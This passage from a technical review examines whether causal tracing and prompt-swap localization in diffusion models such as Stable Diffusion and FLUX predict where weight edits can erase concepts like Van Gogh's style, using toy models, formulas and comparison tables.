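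Both results can be right. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to experiments that copy activations from one run into another, distinguishes two kinds of test. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore a behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was *necessary*. The two style layers may be necessary for Van Gogh's style although neither is sufficient alone. In that case, the other 14 layers cannot produce the style when both style layers receive "a painting", and one style layer with the intact prompt cannot produce it when the other 15 layers receive a damaged one.

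Tests of sufficiency and necessity sometimes agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared causal tracing with knocking out feed-forward layers, which is closer to a test of necessity, and the results agreed closely in both models it studied. But both of those tests covered ten layers at a time, while the two Stable Diffusion experiments also differed in how many layers they changed and what they replaced the prompt with, which may explain some of the contradiction between them.

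One such setting is how the prompt is corrupted. Gaussian noise turns the embedding of "Van Gogh" into a vector that corresponds to no word, and the result depends on how strong the noise is. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using a second prompt instead, because the experimenter then controls exactly what differs between the runs.

However, the result depends on which second prompt is chosen. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a sentence about which country a person leads finds the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that respond to any political leader. For painters, swapping "Van Gogh" for "a painting" finds layers that respond to a painter's name, and many of these may also respond to Monet's. Swapping "Van Gogh" for "Monet" would find the layers that distinguish the two painters, which is more useful for erasing one and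 keeping the other.

The neutral prompts in the LocoGen experiments differ from the original prompts by varying amounts. For a cat, the neutral prompt was a dog, so the swap tested what separates cats from dogs, not what produces a furry animal. For styles, the appendix gives the neutral prompt as just "a painting", which removes the subject as well as the style. A window's CLIP score could therefore fall because the subject, such as a house, disappeared. Losing the subject probably did not decide the result on Stable Diffusion 1.5, since the best window started at layer 8 for style and layer 6 for objects.

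The CLIP threshold also affects which layers count as causal. Suppose the clean picture scores 0.30, the corrupted one 0.20, and the threshold is 0.27. A layer that recovers 60% of the loss scores 0.26 and counts as unimportant, while one that recovers 70% counts as causal. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against such thresholds when searching for components, because several real contributors can each score just below them. LocoGen instead uses a threshold to find the smallest window whose score is low enough, so a stricter threshold can produce a larger set of located layers.

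Using the same two prompts in both directions would remove most of these differences. The *SplitFlux* experiments on FLUX came close to this. Ten blocks were enough to produce the new object, and the old object did not appear without them. At least for two objects in FLUX, localization does seem to find the blocks that determine which one appears.

### Does editing them remove the concept?

A toy network shows how an edit can fail at a layer that tracing scores highly. Suppose layers A and B each add 1 to the strength of Van Gogh's style when they receive his name and 0 when they don't. Layer C adds nothing in either case. The style in the picture is

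$$s = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ a + b + c)\bigr)$$

so either A or B is enough for the full style.

| What the experimenter does | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Style $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupts the prompt everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupts the prompt, restores A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupts the prompt, restores B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edits A to treat "Van Gogh" as "painting" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
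| Edits A and B in this way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trains A to cancel B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trains C to cancel A and B | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Tracing gives layers A and B the highest possible score, but the ordinary edit to A changes nothing. A prompt swap at A would have predicted this.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the general version for networks built from AND, OR and additive connections. Tests that restore activations find every part of an OR connection but not every part of an AND connection, and tests that corrupt activations do the reverse. Both find all the additive parts. The paper also shows that reproducing a behaviour requires only one branch of each OR connection. Completeness is a stricter standard, roughly that nothing outside the chosen set still produces the behaviour. It requires every branch of each OR but only one of each AND. An eraser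 has to meet something like this stricter standard, but a successful restoration may have found only one branch of an OR.

It is unclear whether image models contain such redundant paths. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Basu and colleagues concluded that an editor would have to change every U-Net layer that can restore an object. But the same tracing result would appear if the layers formed a single chain. If information about a cat passes through layers 1, 2 and 3 in turn, restoring any of them repairs everything after it, and damaging any of them breaks the chain, so an editor would need to change only one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same effect in a made-up language model circuit, where restoring one late neuron is enough because its clean value already reflects the earlier components' computation. Corrupting one traced layer in an otherwise clean run would distinguish a chain from redundant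 paths.

The results for artists in the transformer PixArt-α are better evidence of some redundancy, because Van Gogh's style persisted until about 12 of the 28 blocks no longer received his name. The blocks may each add part of the style, or some may be able to produce it on their own.

Backup components would be even harder to find. In language models, some attention heads do little until an experimenter disables another head, then take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. If B were such a backup, its clean activation would be near zero, so restoring it would have no effect, and swapping the prompt at B alone would also change nothing. Editing A would still leave about 70% of the style in place. Experiments have not yet established that diffusion models have backups of this kind.

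#### Activations and weights

Causal tracing restores a layer's activations, but concept erasure changes its weights, and a layer can pass on a style that its weights do not encode. The first self-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 may do this when it processes an image that already looks like a Van Gogh. Nguyen and colleagues make the same distinction between activations and weights to explain why their method, CAD, scores weights. Activations depend on the input, while weights are the same for every prompt, so a localization based on activations describes how the model handled particular prompts. An edit that blocks a concept for one prompt may still let another input produce it, as *Finding Dori* showed for memorized images.

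#### What an edit can do at a layer

The last two rows of the toy table show that the outcome also depends on the kind of edit. Making A respond to "Van Gogh" as it does to "painting" can only remove what A contributes. Training A can make it counteract B. Training C can remove the style even though C doesn't help produce it and would score zero in both tracing and prompt swapping.

Hase and colleagues propose this kind of overriding to explain why edits in language models work at layers with low tracing effects. They find it puzzling that this works so widely, since later layers depend on receiving the right input and models perform badly when their layers are reordered. Wang and Veitch conclude from experiments on single attention heads that even a tiny edit that works as well as any edit could does not show that the behaviour is located where the edit was made, because editing other heads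 may work equally well.

Nguyen and colleagues directly test overriding in an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, in their appendix. CAD finds both the weights that help produce an object and the weights that suppress it. They left the producing weights alone and doubled the suppressing ones. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the objects, averaged over ten erasures.

| Change to the weights | Erased class | Other classes |
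|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Producing weights set to zero | 1.6% | 70.4% |
| Suppressing weights × 1.5 | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Suppressing weights × 2 | 3.5% | 70.6% |
| Suppressing weights × 3 | 0.2% | 35.8% |

Doubling the suppressing weights worked almost as well as removing the producing ones, even though it left all the weights that help draw a parachute in the model. CAD's first-order score predicts this similarity, because doubling a weight moves it as far as setting it to zero, but in the opposite direction. In the worked example, setting weight B to zero raised $J$ by 0.84, and doubling it would lower $J$ by 0.76. The score also predicts that multiplying the weights by 1.5 should have about half the effect of doubling them, but it had almost no effect. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an eraser can suppress an object without changing the weights that produce it.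 It tested single weights, so it does not show that editing a whole low-scoring layer would work as well.

The components that matter can also change during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues made a language model forget how to continue repeated patterns, a skill that depends mainly on attention. The model answered wrongly 95.5% of the time when they trained only the located components and 95.2% when they trained only random ones. They suggest that training only the located components freezes others that would have become important later. Nobody seems to have tracked such changes in an image model during erasure.

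### Does editing there do less harm?

Even if an edit to a located layer removes the concept, another layer may be a better choice. The closed-form edit shows which quantities matter. Let $g_V$ be how strongly a layer's output affects Van Gogh's style in the picture, $g_M$ the same for Monet's style, and $r$ how far the edit moves the layer's output for Van Gogh. The edit moves the output for Monet by $\rho r$, where

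$$\rho = \frac{k_V \cdot k_M}{\lVert k_V \rVert^2}$$

is the overlap between the two painters' input vectors at that layer. If effects are proportional to these movements, the edit removes $g_V r$ of Van Gogh's style and changes Monet's by $g_M \rho r$. Removing all of Van Gogh's style requires $r = 1/g_V$, so the damage to Monet's is

$$\text{damage} = \rho\,\frac{g_M}{g_V}$$

A localization procedure run on Van Gogh measures something like $g_V$ alone. Suppose one layer has $g_V = 1$ and $g_M = 1$, and another has $g_V = 0.5$ and $g_M = 0.1$, with an overlap of 0.8 in both. Localization would select the first layer, where the edit causes damage of 0.8. The second layer needs an edit twice as large, but the damage is only 0.16. This argument doesn't extend to layers with a tiny $g_V$, because the edit would have to be so large that its effects would no longer be proportional to its size.

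In a U-Net, all the cross-attention layers receive the same prompt embeddings, so $\rho$ is the same in each. According to the formula, choosing a different layer can then reduce the damage to Monet only if that layer matters less for Monet relative to Van Gogh. But in Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoGen's examples for both painters point to layer 8, so localization gives little reason to expect an edit there to spare Monet. In DeepFloyd, the examples point to layer 12 for Van Gogh and layer 16 for Monet, which would be more promising if the edit worked on that model.

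In diffusion transformers, another option is to edit the layer where the text enters the model. This layer processes every prompt, so it has no special connection to Van Gogh. But words may still have fairly separate vectors there, whereas later blocks mix them with each other and with the image. An edit that responds mainly to one vector could then be precise even in a matrix that every concept uses. All later blocks would also receive the altered text, so there would be no need to find each place where the model uses the name. This would explain why UCE erased far more objects from FLUX at the text entry than LocoEdit did at its selected attention layers. The explanation is untested. Testing it would require measuring how much concepts overlap at each layer and comparing that with the damage caused by editing there.

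Nguyen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that weights serve several concepts. They concluded this after removing weights outside the feed-forward layers made the model worse at generating other objects. When they varied how many weights they removed, other classes got worse mainly after the target had almost disappeared, so removing fewer weights can avoid some of the damage.

Xiahou and colleagues argue that selecting neurons is too imprecise because one neuron can represent several unrelated things. They infer this partly from the lower image quality that earlier erasers cause, which is weak evidence on its own because a poor loss or too much training could also lower quality. CAD's results for painters fit this view, since removing one style could also affect a similar one, but Nguyen and colleagues only suggest that shared weights are the reason.

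*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (October 2026) found, by contrast, that localization can help choose where to intervene. Its method, LoCo, is for models that build an image from coarse to fine scales instead of removing noise, and it locates a concept by layer, scale and position in the image. Restricting the intervention to these locations made erasure more effective, preserved image quality and reduced computation. Locating the scale and position as well as the layer may help because the same layer can affect two concepts at different stages of generation. To attribute the gains to localization, the restricted intervention would also have to outperform one applied to a random set of locations of the same size.

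### When localization should predict editing

The best reply to these objections is that localization should predict the result of an edit when both change the model in similar ways. Tracing a U-Net layer has little in common with rewriting a key matrix, so it unsurprisingly does little to predict the effect of the rewrite. Swapping the prompt at a cross-attention layer is much closer to editing that layer's key and value matrices, and in one case the two are identical.

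Let $c_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ in the original prompt and $c'_i$ its counterpart in the neutral prompt. Suppose an edit changes the matrices of every layer in a set $S$ so that, for every token,

$$\widetilde W_K c_i = W_K c'_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \widetilde W_V c_i = W_V c'_i$$

Given the same image features, an edited layer then produces the same output as a layer that receives the neutral prompt. The next layer receives the same features in both cases, and so does every later layer through all the denoising steps. The edited model therefore generates exactly the picture that the prompt swap produced.

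*TRACE* (2025) proves a related theorem for edits that map a concept's token to a neutral one in cross-attention. Given any prompt containing the concept, the edited model generates what the original would generate if the neutral word replaced it. This holds exactly only if the other tokens have the same embeddings in both prompts. In CLIP they don't. For example, in a prompt naming Van Gogh, the positions after "Gogh" also carry information about the painter.

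Real edits, such as LocoEdit's fit to one token per prompt, match a prompt swap less closely. *SPEED* (2025) edits only the value matrices and reports that this is enough to erase a concept, so swapping only the values would be a closer test for that method. Most importantly, a swap affects one picture while an edit affects every later prompt, so even an exact match would not show whether the edit damages Monet.

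The evidence from image models mostly fits the idea that similarity helps:

| Localization | Edit | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of setting a weight to zero | Set the top weights to zero | Very high | Objects almost disappear |
| Prompt swap in a U-Net | New key and value matrices | High | Styles and objects fade |
| Restored output at one text-encoder token | New output at the same token | Same place, opposite test | Works at the located layer, not at the other 11 |
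| Attention layers zeroed on everyday captions | New key and value matrices | Low | Little effect on styles, some on objects |

To adapt LocoEdit to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX (last row), Kumar and colleagues took 100 random COCO captions, set the keys and values of three neighbouring layers to zero, and measured how far the CLIP score fell. This procedure selected layers 18–20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layers 1–3 in FLUX. Because the captions did not name the concepts to erase, it found layers that matter for prompts in general. LocoEdit's poor results on these models are therefore weak evidence against localizing a particular concept.

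The rows also differ in model, edit and target, so similarity is only one possible reason for the pattern. The first row is the strongest support for this explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues directly compared predicted and actual effects. Similarity helped CAD predict what would remove an object, but UCE and RECE preserved other objects better on the same model without scoring any weights.

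The main evidence against using localization to choose which layers to edit comes from language models. Tracing predicted editing success only slightly better in Fact Forcing, the editing task designed to match tracing most closely. In masked diffusion language models, the correlation across layers between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect fell in later layers while edits continued to work across a much wider range, as one would expect if edits there can override other layers. Both models were tested with the same localization and editing methods, so how closely those methods match each other cannot explain the difference.

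That study stopped relying on tracing to choose where to edit and instead tested edits directly at different tokens and layers. Making localization more similar to the edit also leads towards trying fast edits at each layer.

### What remains untested in image models

| Explanation | Evidence from image models | Experiment still needed |
|---|---|---|
| A layer can be necessary but not sufficient | Indirect, from different tests on Stable Diffusion 1 | Both tests on the same layers with the same two prompts |
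| Redundant paths keep a concept alive | Suggestive results for Van Gogh in PixArt-α | Edit paths separately and together |
| Backup components take over after an edit | None | Measure other layers' activations before and after an edit |
| An edit can override the parts that produce a concept | Direct for single weights | Train low-scoring layers |
| Shared weights spread damage to other concepts | Direct for weights, only reasoned for layers | Compare damage to similar concepts layer by layer |
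| Important components move during fine-tuning | None | Repeat localization during training |
| Similar interventions make localization more predictive | Indirect, from different methods and models | Compare swaps and edits at every layer |

One experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 could address several of these gaps. The model has 15 windows of two adjacent cross-attention layers. For each window, researchers could generate pictures with Van Gogh's name withheld from those two layers, and then with it withheld from all the others. They could then apply LocoEdit to the window and generate pictures for both Van Gogh and Monet. Using 50 prompts for each of these four conditions would require 3,000 pictures, fewer than one LocoGen search on SD-XL. The results would show whether the windows with the largest effect in a prompt swap are also the best ones to edit, and whether editing them leaves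 Monet's style intact.
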